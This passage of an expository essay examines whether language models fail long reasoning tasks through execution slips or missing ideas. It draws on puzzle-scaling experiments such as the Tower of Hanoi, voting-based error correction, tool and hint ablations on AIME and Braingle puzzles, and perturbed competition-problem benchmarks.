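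Dziri and colleagues also proved that errors compound exponentially under certain assumptions. In their proof, a solver goes wrong at a step with probability ε and returns from a wrong value to the right one with probability at most c, so its success rate on very long tasks cannot exceed c/(c + ε). They assumed that c is tiny, because only luck would turn a wrong value into a right one. A reasoning model that checks its work could have a much larger c. If ε is 1% and c is 9%, the ceiling is 90%.

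### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple applied the method to reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- The Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks.
- Checker Jumping, in which N red and N blue checkers on a line swap sides through a single gap, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour. It takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
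- River Crossing, in which N actors and their N agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The number of crossings grows roughly in proportion to N.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The number of moves again grows roughly in proportion to N.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

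The non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, scores fell to zero at around eight disks. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their scores fell to zero, although most had plenty of their token allowance left.

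The researchers then put a solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same problem size. A model that lacked only the idea should have done better once given it. Shojaee and colleagues took the result as evidence that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps. A narrower explanation also fits the result. The models may have already known the recursive method, a standard textbook example, and made mistakes executing it.

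The experiment is less informative for Checker Jumping because the prompt contained only a search procedure, which tries each legal move in turn and backs up from dead ends. With two checkers of each colour, this search reaches its first dead end after two moves. The model still had to find the solution, so the prompt did not isolate execution as the Tower of Hanoi prompt did.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and short programs

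Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, argued that the design of the experiments had produced the collapse. Its decisive objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve such cases, and they dropped these cases from a revised version of their paper.

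Another objection was that a full answer could exceed the models' token limit. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so the 1,023 moves for ten disks take about 10,000, and a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out at 12 or 13 disks. Some outputs broke off with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But Lawsen conceded that most models had collapsed before nine disks. He suggested that they had stopped early because they misjudged their own limits.

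The models made mistakes long before they could run out of space, which counts against this suggestion. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, around move 100 of 1,023. The researchers also left out puzzles with more than 12 disks in the revised paper.

Lawsen also changed the form of the answer. He asked several models for a program in the language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. He reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials, with answers under 5,000 tokens. The program needs only a few lines, shown here in Python:

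```
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print(n, source, target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

A model that writes this program has expressed the whole idea, for any number of disks. Asking for a list of moves tests whether it can also execute the program itself. But the program is not evidence that the model could have invented the recursion, since it may have remembered it. Shojaee and colleagues gave much the same reason for not letting the models use tools, noting that the algorithms are well known and probably in the training data. That makes it harder to attribute the Tower of Hanoi failures to a missing concept.

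A constant error rate per move would explain why errors come early in long puzzles, since under the pⁿ formula the first error comes after 1/(1 − p) moves on average, however long the puzzle is. Other details do not fit a constant rate. If half the attempts had gone wrong by move 40, the same error rate would mean that a model solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at that size. It also made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. Its error rate per move therefore seems to have depended on the size of the puzzle.

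The researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, so it always chose its most likely next token. It collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% with sampling. Unlucky random choices were therefore not the main cause. Execution errors could still be the main cause, because a model can get a step wrong every time even without random choices.

River Crossing supports Apple's side more strongly, even without the impossible instances. Three pairs need only 11 crossings, and a solver that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete the puzzle about 90% of the time. The models mostly failed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error around the fourth crossing, so the length of the solution cannot explain the failures. The solver has to search for crossings that keep everyone safe, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few such puzzles in training.

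Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it only River Crossing cases that have solutions. The model reliably solved a case with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easy if each actor and their agent travel as a unit. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back for the next, and this repeats until all 100 pairs have crossed, which takes 197 trips. No actor is ever apart from their own agent, so no rule can be broken. The shorter puzzle is harder because two pairs don't fit in a boat for three, which makes this pattern impossible.

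In the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the whole problem. Starting from a half-finished position may have added to the difficulty, since the model had to work out which part of the recursion came next. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards. In most of their failures, the copies made only legal moves but shifted disks back and forth without making progress, because they had lost track of the plan rather than slipped in carrying it out.

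### Giving the model the plan

A cleaner test of execution gives the model the knowledge and the plan, so that it only has to carry out the steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) supplied the knowledge as a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words, and the plan as a sequence of those words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

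Nearly all the models got the first step right. When they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Larger models went longer before making a mistake, although the task needed no extra knowledge. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption that p is constant.

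To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. With only correct totals in the record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, because the text was longer. Inserting wrong totals lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the share of wrong totals. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make new errors when the record contains its own earlier ones. Models with over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) stayed almost perfectly accurate with a long correct record but still became less accurate with a faulty one. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and they reasoned about each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

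Errors in the record also affect answers outside arithmetic. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice science questions after showing them wrong answers, presented as coming from a user or from the model itself. The models often repeated these wrong answers, and did so more as the number of mistakes grew. They also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one.

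Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the pⁿ formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps and Gemini's to one in about 540. Both models are over 99.8% reliable per step, but GPT-5 can handle a task 18 times as long. These error rates are approximate because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, rather than in a strict chain of steps.

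The kind of step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the Qwen3 family kept an accurate count when each step only required adding 1 and writing down the result. The same family failed at the running total, which requires a lookup and an addition of two-digit numbers at each step. Two tasks with the same number of steps can therefore differ greatly in computational difficulty.

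### Errors that build up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the pⁿ formula fits such data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies accumulate as a model processes a long sequence of similar tokens, and that it writes a wrong token when their combined size crosses a threshold. In their formula, r measures the noise per token and q the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q = 2, the chance of a correct answer to a task of length c is

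1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

If a solver succeeds half the time on a task of 100 steps, the pⁿ formula gives it a success rate of 81% on 31 steps and 17% on 255, while the accumulated-noise formula gives 99.9% and 10%. The second formula allows for near-perfect performance on short tasks followed by a steep drop, which is closer to what Apple's researchers saw between five and eight disks.

The two researchers tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Their Tower of Hanoi test always had ten disks, and they varied how many of the opening moves the model had to write. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised list of moves would not help. They also told the model how to choose the disk for each move, by writing the move's number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is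 third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, and the formula fitted the fall well. This is good evidence that execution alone can produce a collapse, because the rule leaves almost nothing to work out.

The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, because accuracy varied erratically with the number of digits. When the prompt specified a digit-by-digit procedure, accuracy followed the formula's curve. The model had probably been choosing different methods for different lengths. An experimenter who lengthens a calculation therefore cannot assume that the solver keeps using the same method.

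A change of notation also reduced the errors without shortening the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to turn the numbers into polynomials and multiply those, so 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, where the powers of x label each digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash did better than the more capable Pro did with an ordinary one.

### A million moves without an error

If slips cause the collapse, ordinary error correction should prevent it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system makes a separate request for each move, with only the information needed for that move. It repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and it discards badly formatted responses because they are more likely to be wrong.

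If a model gives the correct move with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the correct move wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 99% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, which leaves a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. With k = 4, it goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, and the chance rises to 99%. Without voting, the chance is effectively zero. Fairly small non-reasoning models were good enough for the experiment.

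The calculation assumes that repeated answers are independent and that the correct one is the most common. This is reasonable for a simple move, but much less so for an idea that a model finds once in a thousand attempts, because it would usually lose the vote. The researchers also decided in advance what counted as a step, so their method removes computational difficulty from a task that someone already knows how to divide.

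The requests in the Gemini 2.5 Pro replication were also short, but each covered several moves, and the replication used no voting. *LEAD* (2026) compares cutting off older text with making every step a separate task, as ways of reducing the load on a model. Reliable execution came mainly from separating the steps.

### Adjustable benchmarks and newer models

A program can generate puzzles of any length, so the method also suits benchmarks. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built *BeyondBench*, which has 44 kinds of task, and tested 101 models on it. Generating new problems reduces the risk of data contamination. To avoid the objection about output limits, the benchmark estimates how many tokens a solution needs and chooses a problem size that fits. For the Tower of Hanoi, it allows 12 tokens per move and gives at most eight disks to a model that can write 32,000 tokens.

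A longer addition problem repeats the same procedure more times, but a larger Sudoku or graph-colouring problem can require much more search, or a technique that smaller ones did not need. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest group of tasks, which includes both kinds of problem, so that average does not measure only how well the model carries out a longer procedure.

Later models solve longer puzzles but show the same pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), every model solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, all solved the first three levels and none solved the fifth.

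*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested the more recent Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8. The task uses a hidden formula with many terms. Each term is 1 only if its own on/off switch is on and three particular bits, out of twelve, are all 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms are 1. The model receives the first g terms and 32 examples of inputs and outputs, and must find the next term. It can calculate the known terms for each example, remove their effect from the output, and find which three bits explain what is left. The method is the same for every g, but the work grows in proportion to g.

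With 15 known terms and no tools, Sol 5.6 was right in 10 of 10 cases and Opus 4.8 in 6 of 10. With 127 terms, each was right in 3 of 100 cases. With 255 terms, Sol 5.6 was right in 1 of 100 and Opus 4.8 in none, about what guessing would give. Both were nearly always right when they could run code.

A modest rate of slips could produce this fall. About half the switches are on in any example, so working through all 32 examples takes about 240 term evaluations for g = 15 and about 2,030 for g = 127. If one evaluation in 580 went wrong and every error spoiled the answer, the success rates would be 66% and 3%. A model might skip some examples or notice an inconsistency, so the true error rate could be higher. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which can probably handle more terms before they fail.

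## Giving the solver a calculator or the key idea

In an ablation, researchers remove one source of difficulty and measure how much the solver improves. This is the opposite of lengthening a calculation to make execution harder. If a solver that had failed succeeds with a calculator, the difficulty was computational, and if it succeeds when told the key idea, the difficulty was conceptual. Both rules have exceptions, which an experimenter may notice only after trying the two kinds of help together as well as separately.

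### Four success rates for one problem

A solver can be given a tool, the key idea, both or neither, so one problem has four success rates. In the simplest case, the formula q = α × ε, from Hasan and colleagues, predicts each rate q, where α is the chance of finding a workable strategy and ε is the chance of completing it. A perfect tool would raise ε to 1, and a perfect statement of the idea would raise α to 1.

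| | No tool | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| **No idea** | α × ε | α |
| **Idea stated** | ε | 1 |

If α and ε are both 30%, the solver succeeds 9% of the time unaided, 30% of the time with either kind of help, and 100% of the time with both. Each kind of help adds 21 percentage points alone, but together they add 91. The extra 49 points are the interaction, which equals (1 − α)(1 − ε) under this formula. An experimenter who tested only the tool might attribute the remaining 70% failure rate to missing ideas, even though the idea alone would also add only 21 points.

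Real results can follow other patterns. The figures below are invented.

| Neither | Tool only | Idea only | Both | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% | The solver had a method but could not carry it out. |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% | The solver lacked the idea, and the rest was easy. |
| 9% | 30% | 30% | 100% | The solver often lacked the idea and often failed to carry it out. |
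| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | The tool and the idea can replace each other. |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Something else is missing, such as a theorem, or the solver misread the question. |

The formula fails when either the calculator or the key idea is enough on its own. In that case, the calculator lets the solver replace the original strategy with a different one, usually a search that would take far too long by hand.

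Some of the experiments on long procedures fill in parts of this table. Apple's researchers gave models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and saw no improvement, which suggests that the models weren't failing for lack of the key idea. When Koplow and colleagues let their models run code, the models went from almost never succeeding on the longest formulas to almost always succeeding.

### Counting triples with and without code

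Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME I, which Grok 4 rarely solved without code, can be solved with either kind of help. Contestants must find the number of ordered triples of positive integers up to 3⁶ = 729 whose cubes sum to a multiple of 3⁷ = 2187, then give the remainder when that number is divided by 1,000.

A program can test all 729³ triples within minutes, or it can tally remainders and finish almost at once:

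```
from collections import Counter
M = 3**7
tally = Counter(a**3 % M for a in range(1, 3**6 + 1))
N = sum(tally[r] * tally[s] * tally[-(r + s) % M]
        for r in tally for s in tally)
print(N, N % 1000)
```

The third line divides every cube by 2187 and counts how often each remainder occurs. There are only 507 different remainders. Any two determine the third, so the program multiplies the three counts and adds up the products. It prints 885735 and 735.

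Solving the problem by hand requires some structure, and *2025 AIME I Problem 15*, from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, gives a short solution. The cube of a multiple of 3 is a multiple of 27, and the cube of any other whole number is 1 more or 1 less than a multiple of 9. If exactly two of the three numbers are multiples of 3, the sum of the cubes differs from a multiple of 9 by 1. If none of them is, the sum differs from a multiple of 9 by 1 or 3. Neither sum can be a multiple of 9, so neither can be a multiple of 2187, and two cases remain.

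- **Exactly one number is a multiple of 3.** There are 3 choices for its position, 243 for its value and 486 for one of the other two numbers. The cube of the last number must then leave one particular remainder on division by 2187, which is 1 more or 1 less than a multiple of 9. There are 486 remainders of this kind, and the 486 candidates have cubes with 486 different remainders, so exactly one candidate fits. This case has 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 triples.
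- **All three are multiples of 3.** Dividing each number by 3 takes a factor of 27 out of the sum. The question becomes how many triples of numbers up to 243 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 81. Only a number's remainder on division by 27 matters here, and each remainder occurs nine times, so the count is 9³ = 729 times the count for numbers up to 27. The same two cases arise there, with 486 and 243 triples, for a total of 729. This case therefore has 729 × 729 = 531,441 triples.

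The total is 885,735, as the program found. None of the arithmetic is hard. The solution saves work by using remainders on division by 9 and the fact that each suitable remainder has exactly one cube root. Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 15*, a wiki page where readers post solutions, includes one that uses less structure. That solution sorts the numbers by their remainders on division by 3, works through nine classes, and then splits those classes repeatedly.

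Another solution on the page began as a chatbot's answer. It writes the count as a sum of many terms and wrongly claims that all but one of them vanish, which leaves 3¹¹ = 177,147. Someone else counted the triples with a simple program and found that this result was too small by a factor of 5. The person with the chatbot's answer then multiplied by 5 at the end, which made the answer right but didn't fix the argument. The mistake is easy to see in a much smaller version. For numbers up to 3 whose cubes must add up to a multiple of 9, the same argument gives 3 triples, but there are 7.

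### AIME scores with Python

xAI, the company that makes Grok, had reported higher AIME scores for Grok 4 with a Python tool than without one. Epoch AI, in an evaluation that xAI commissioned, objected that people write these problems for contestants working by hand and do not intend them to stay hard for someone who can program. The triples problem was its example. No model in the independent results that Epoch AI consulted had solved it without code.

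The objection applies to a with-tool score reported alone. Comparing scores from the same model with and without the tool is an ablation and can be informative, but laboratories do not always publish both. With code available, the 2025 AIME hardly distinguishes four of OpenAI's 2025 models. In one chart, OpenAI reports with-tool scores of 99.5% for o4-mini, 98.7% for gpt-oss-20b, 98.4% for o3 and 97.9% for gpt-oss-120b. The year's two AIME papers have 30 problems in total, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than the 1.6-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. The smaller gpt-oss model even scored slightly higher than the larger one.

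Newer models score so high that a tool can add little. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 94.5% on the 2026 AIME, in a summary of results that does not mention tools. If the model had no tools, Python could add at most 3 points to its 2025 score and 5.5 to its 2026 score.

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects, has been run with and without tools. According to jc-aiwiki, which tabulates results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), tools raised Claude Mythos 5's score from 59.0% to 64.5% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 49.8% to 57.9%. That reduced Mythos 5's failures by about 13% and Opus 4.8's by about 16%. These gains are weak evidence about calculation, because most of the test is not mathematics. If the tools include a search engine, they also supply background knowledge.

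### Scoring the formula apart from the arithmetic

In a cleaner tool ablation, the solver writes a formula and a program does the arithmetic. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* with two collections of school word problems: GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps, and SVAMP, whose problems take one. CoT stands for chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.

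In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The researchers tested each model in four ways:

- It reads the problem and gives the answer, 10.
- It reads the formula 12 × (50/60) and gives its value.
- It reads the problem and gives the formula, without working it out.
- It reads a version with letters, in which Weng earns x dollars an hour and works for y minutes, and gives x × (y/60).

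Giving a model the formula supplies the key idea but no tool for the calculation. If the model is asked only for the formula, it has to find the idea itself, and software checks whether the formula is right. It cannot use that software to search for an answer, as a model with Python could.

The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. When they had to answer GSM8K questions without intermediate steps, they were better at writing formulas than at working them out. Writing out the steps then helped mostly with the arithmetic, as these average gains for the four larger models show:

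| Task | Gain from writing out steps (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Answer the word problem | 62.8 |
| Work out a given formula | 58.7 |
| Write the formula with numbers | 17.6 |
| Write the formula with letters | 6.7 |

On the one-step SVAMP problems, even small models did the arithmetic well, often better than they wrote the formula. How well models did arithmetic relative to writing formulas therefore depended on the length of the calculation, as expected if the difficulty was computational.

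Cheng and colleagues conclude that arithmetic limits these models far more than formulation does when they answer without intermediate steps. The comparison somewhat favours formulas, because a model writes a formula one symbol at a time and can settle one operation before going on to the next, whereas it must produce a final number almost at once. The models also made many formulation errors without intermediate steps. The 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote the correct formula with letters for only 45.7% of the problems, and the largest Qwen model for 76.8%.

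The letter version also does not measure exactly the skill that the original problem needs. With intermediate steps, Llama wrote the correct letter formula 56.7% of the time. Its score on the original problems rose by 64.8 points, so it was at least 64.8%. The model therefore solved some problems for which it could not write the general formula. It may have worked step by step without forming a single expression, or seen some of the original problems in training.

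The researchers also looked for the two stages inside the models, using simpler problems with one or two operations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the choice of operation appeared around layers 13 and 14, the numbers at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation around layer 18. To test this, they took the internal state from a problem whose answer was x − y and inserted it while the model was working on 5 + 3. The model's preferred answer changed from 8 to 2. This is good evidence that the model represents the operation separately from the numbers, at least in very short problems.

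Choosing between adding and subtracting takes only a modest idea, however. The models can already perform all the operations they need, so the experiment separates setting up a problem from calculating the answer. It does not test whether a model can find a method it lacks.

### Hints for hard puzzles

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, tested the effect of giving the solver the key idea. They took the 250 mathematics puzzles and 250 logic puzzles that users of the website Braingle rated hardest. Students from a university mathematics club removed ambiguous puzzles, leaving 242 in mathematics and 236 in logic, and wrote hints for those that had none. Seven models attempted the puzzles with and without the hints. The researchers also tried a prompt stating that brute force, meaning guessing and checking or going through every possibility, would receive no credit.

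The researchers used o3 to mark the answers against human solutions and to decide whether each solution used brute force. Results for five of the models on the mathematics puzzles were as follows:

| Model | Correct, no hint | Correct, hint | Brute force, no hint | Brute force, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79.6% | 82.8% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 72.4% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 69.2% | 24.1% | 20.5% |
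| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.0% | 56.0% | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Llama 70B (R1 distilled) | 42.4% | 45.6% | 33.6% | 28.4% |

Over both sets of puzzles, hints raised accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons, but never by more than 5.6 percentage points. Hints removed about a sixth of the failures by o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on the mathematics puzzles, but neither model improved on the 50 hardest of these. A gain of three points is only seven or eight puzzles, so chance could explain many of the individual differences, though probably not the overall tendency for hints to help.

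If most failures came from a missing idea, good hints would probably have helped more. One reason they didn't may be that a puzzle often needs several ideas. By o3's count, human solutions to the mathematics puzzles averaged 6.4 steps, of which 2.0 were creative. If a solver finds each of two ideas independently 30% of the time, telling it one raises its chance of having both from 9% to only 30%. The number of creative steps is uncertain because it depends on the judge. In human solutions to the hardest mathematics puzzles, o3 labeled 2.1 of 7.8 steps creative, while DeepSeek-R1 labeled 3.9.

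Han and colleagues report that the strongest models, given a summary of the steps, could correctly solve even very hard puzzles that they had failed unaided. This fits the view that the models lacked the ideas but could carry them out, though a summary of every step may also remove most of the calculation.

A solver can also be given a helpful fact and miss its significance. One puzzle asks for a six-digit number and includes a long clue about adding six rearrangements of it. The rearrangements are the six rotations of the digits, so every digit appears once in every place and the total is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. The human solution starts from this clue, which leaves few candidates. The o3 solution left the clue until last and added up the six numbers by hand for the candidate it had found, without reducing the sum to a multiple of 111,111.

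### Does brute force mean that the idea was missing?

Human solvers used brute force about as often as o3 did, but mostly on different puzzles. On the mathematics puzzles that o3 answered without a hint, 13.0% of o3's solutions and 11.0% of the human solutions used brute force. The two overlapped on only 3.5% of the puzzles.

Without a hint, DeepSeek-V3 used brute force on 85% of the arithmetic puzzles but only about 21% of the geometry puzzles. Arithmetic puzzles often have few candidate answers, so checking them may be a sensible approach.

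In one example, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts. If Sandy gave Sue the same sum instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount. The first two conditions mean that Sue has 7k dollars and Sandy 5k, for some whole number k. Without further instructions, o3 got this far and then searched through the roughly 143,000 possible values of k.

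When the prompt ruled out brute force, o3 found an equation for moving the digit. If Sue's amount has n digits, with first digit d and the rest forming the number R, then it equals d × 10ⁿ⁻¹ + R, and Sandy's equals 10R + d. Since Sandy has five sevenths of what Sue has,

65R = d × (5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7)

The left side is a multiple of 13 and d is a single digit, so 13 must divide the bracket. For amounts up to a million, this happens only when n = 6. The left side is also a multiple of 5 but the bracket is not, so d = 5. Then R = 38,461, and Sue has $538,461 and Sandy $384,615.

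The second prompt contained no hint about digits or equations. o3 could find the idea without one, and had searched because searching was allowed. Across the mathematics puzzles, the prompt against brute force also cut o3's use of it from 13.0% to 6.3%, while accuracy stayed at 79.6%. These figures describe only written solutions, though, and a model may search in its private reasoning and then write up a tidier argument.

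### Hints that do too much, and programs that search

The main weakness of a hint experiment is that a hint can reveal part of the answer as well as supply an idea. For example, a hint for the Sandy and Sue puzzle that mentioned six-digit numbers beginning with 5 would give away much of the answer, and a solver could finish without understanding why the answer works.

Hints can also shorten the calculation. On the rotated parabola problem from the same AIME, a solver might always set up the quartic equation but solve it correctly only half the time. If told that the rotation amounts to a reflection, it needs to solve only a quadratic and always succeeds. The solver already had a workable method, so the 50-point gain comes from easier algebra, though it could be mistaken for a conceptual gain. With algebra software, the solver would succeed with or without the hint. If a hint still helps a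 solver that has a suitable tool, that is much better evidence that the solver was missing an idea.

Hints of different strengths help as well. For the triples problem, LIVE by Po-Shen Loh offers a small hint and a big one. With the small hint, the solver learns which remainders matter and that cubes of numbers not divisible by 3 are 1 more or less than a multiple of 9, but still has to find the cases and count them. The big hint rules out the impossible cases, gives the number of cube roots in the next case and tells the solver to repeat the argument in the last one, which leaves mostly multiplication. Success with the small hint would show that a solver can build most of the plan itself, whereas needing the big hint would show only that it can follow one. An experimenter can also try a true but useless hint of the same length to check whether extra text alone changes the results.

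Tool experiments have the opposite problem, because a solver may use a program to search for an answer that the problem's author expected it to reason out. One remedy is to provide a calculator that evaluates expressions but cannot run loops. Another is to make the problem too large to search. If the triples problem allowed numbers up to 3³⁹, about 4 × 10¹⁸, and asked for multiples of 3⁴⁰, no computer could tally all the cubes. The hand method would need only twelve rounds of dividing by 3 to reduce the problem to the count for numbers up to 27, and would give 3⁸⁰. A solver with Python might still guess the rule from small cases, since the counts for numbers up to 27, 729 and 19,683 are 3 × 3⁵, 5 × 3¹¹ and 7 × 3¹⁷.

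## Changing problems so that the familiar method fails

A model may solve a problem with a method it learned from similar problems, without understanding why the method works. Researchers test for this with perturbed problems, which are existing problems with slight alterations. A model that has learned the method should still succeed if the method works on the altered problem. Otherwise, it has to detect that the method fails and find another.

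### One problem, changed in four ways

Suppose the problem is to find the smallest value of x + 9/x for positive x. The square of √x − 3/√x cannot be negative, and expanding it gives x + 9/x ≥ 6. Equality holds when x = 3, so the answer is 6. Someone who has seen a few such problems may remember only the rule of doubling the square root of the numerator.

- **New name.** For t + 9/t, the answer is still 6.
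- **New number.** For x + 16/x, the same rule gives 8.
- **Longer calculation.** For x + 7921/x, the rule gives 178, but the solver has to find that 7921 is 89².
- **New condition.** If x must be at least 4, the rule still gives 6, which is now wrong because x cannot be 3. The expression increases from x = 3 onwards, so its smallest value is at x = 4, where it equals 6.25.

The new condition adds almost no arithmetic. A solver that answers 6 has used a remembered rule where it does not apply. The answer 6.25 is weaker evidence of understanding, because checking the endpoints of an interval is also a standard procedure.

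Many earlier experiments changed only the surface of school word problems. Even so, in one result collected in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), adding a single clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%.

### Competition problems with a changed condition

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made both kinds of change to 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple version of each problem, which the original method still solves, and a hard version, which it does not. Both versions stay close to the original wording but have new answers. The 18 models had no tools, because a brute-force program would have solved many of the problems. These are the scores of five of them:

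| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Every model did worse on the hard versions, but these were also harder in other ways, since the annotators often raised the degree of a polynomial, removed a symmetry or made a number too large for brute force. Huang and colleagues read wrong answers to hard versions of problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, meaning that the model overlooked the changed condition or applied the old technique without checking that it still fitted. The rest were ordinary errors, such as wrong arithmetic and missed cases.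 These estimates rest on only 20 errors.

One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 choices and 10 of them work, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. The three must therefore sit in consecutive seats with the second presenter in the middle, which happens a third as often, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of 20 attempts. In three of the ten wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as the original one and followed the original reasoning. The original count is still useful, so this hard version needs an extra step more than a new method.

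In another hard version, the task is to find the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, whereas the original task was to find every solution. o1-mini failed in 5 of 20 attempts, each time by giving all the solutions. These errors seem to come from memory of the original question, but they are poor evidence that o1-mini lacked a concept, since the correct answer was among the solutions it gave.

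The researchers also showed models the original problem and its solution before the modified one. On the simple versions, where the solution still applied, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58.4% to 83.2%. On the hard versions, 24 of o1-mini's answers changed from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. Some of these changes are probably variation between attempts, but the result is consistent with a familiar solution misleading the model about as often as it helps.

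### New names and new settings

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) makes a larger-scale comparison between renaming variables and changing a problem's content. Its benchmark, PutnamGAP, uses 1,051 problems from the Putnam Competition, a North American contest for undergraduates. Each problem has four versions in which the variables have descriptive, unrelated, misleading or garbled new names. In one misleading version, the volume of an object is called "surfacearea". A fifth version, the rewrite, has a new setting and a new answer but keeps the overall plan of the proof.

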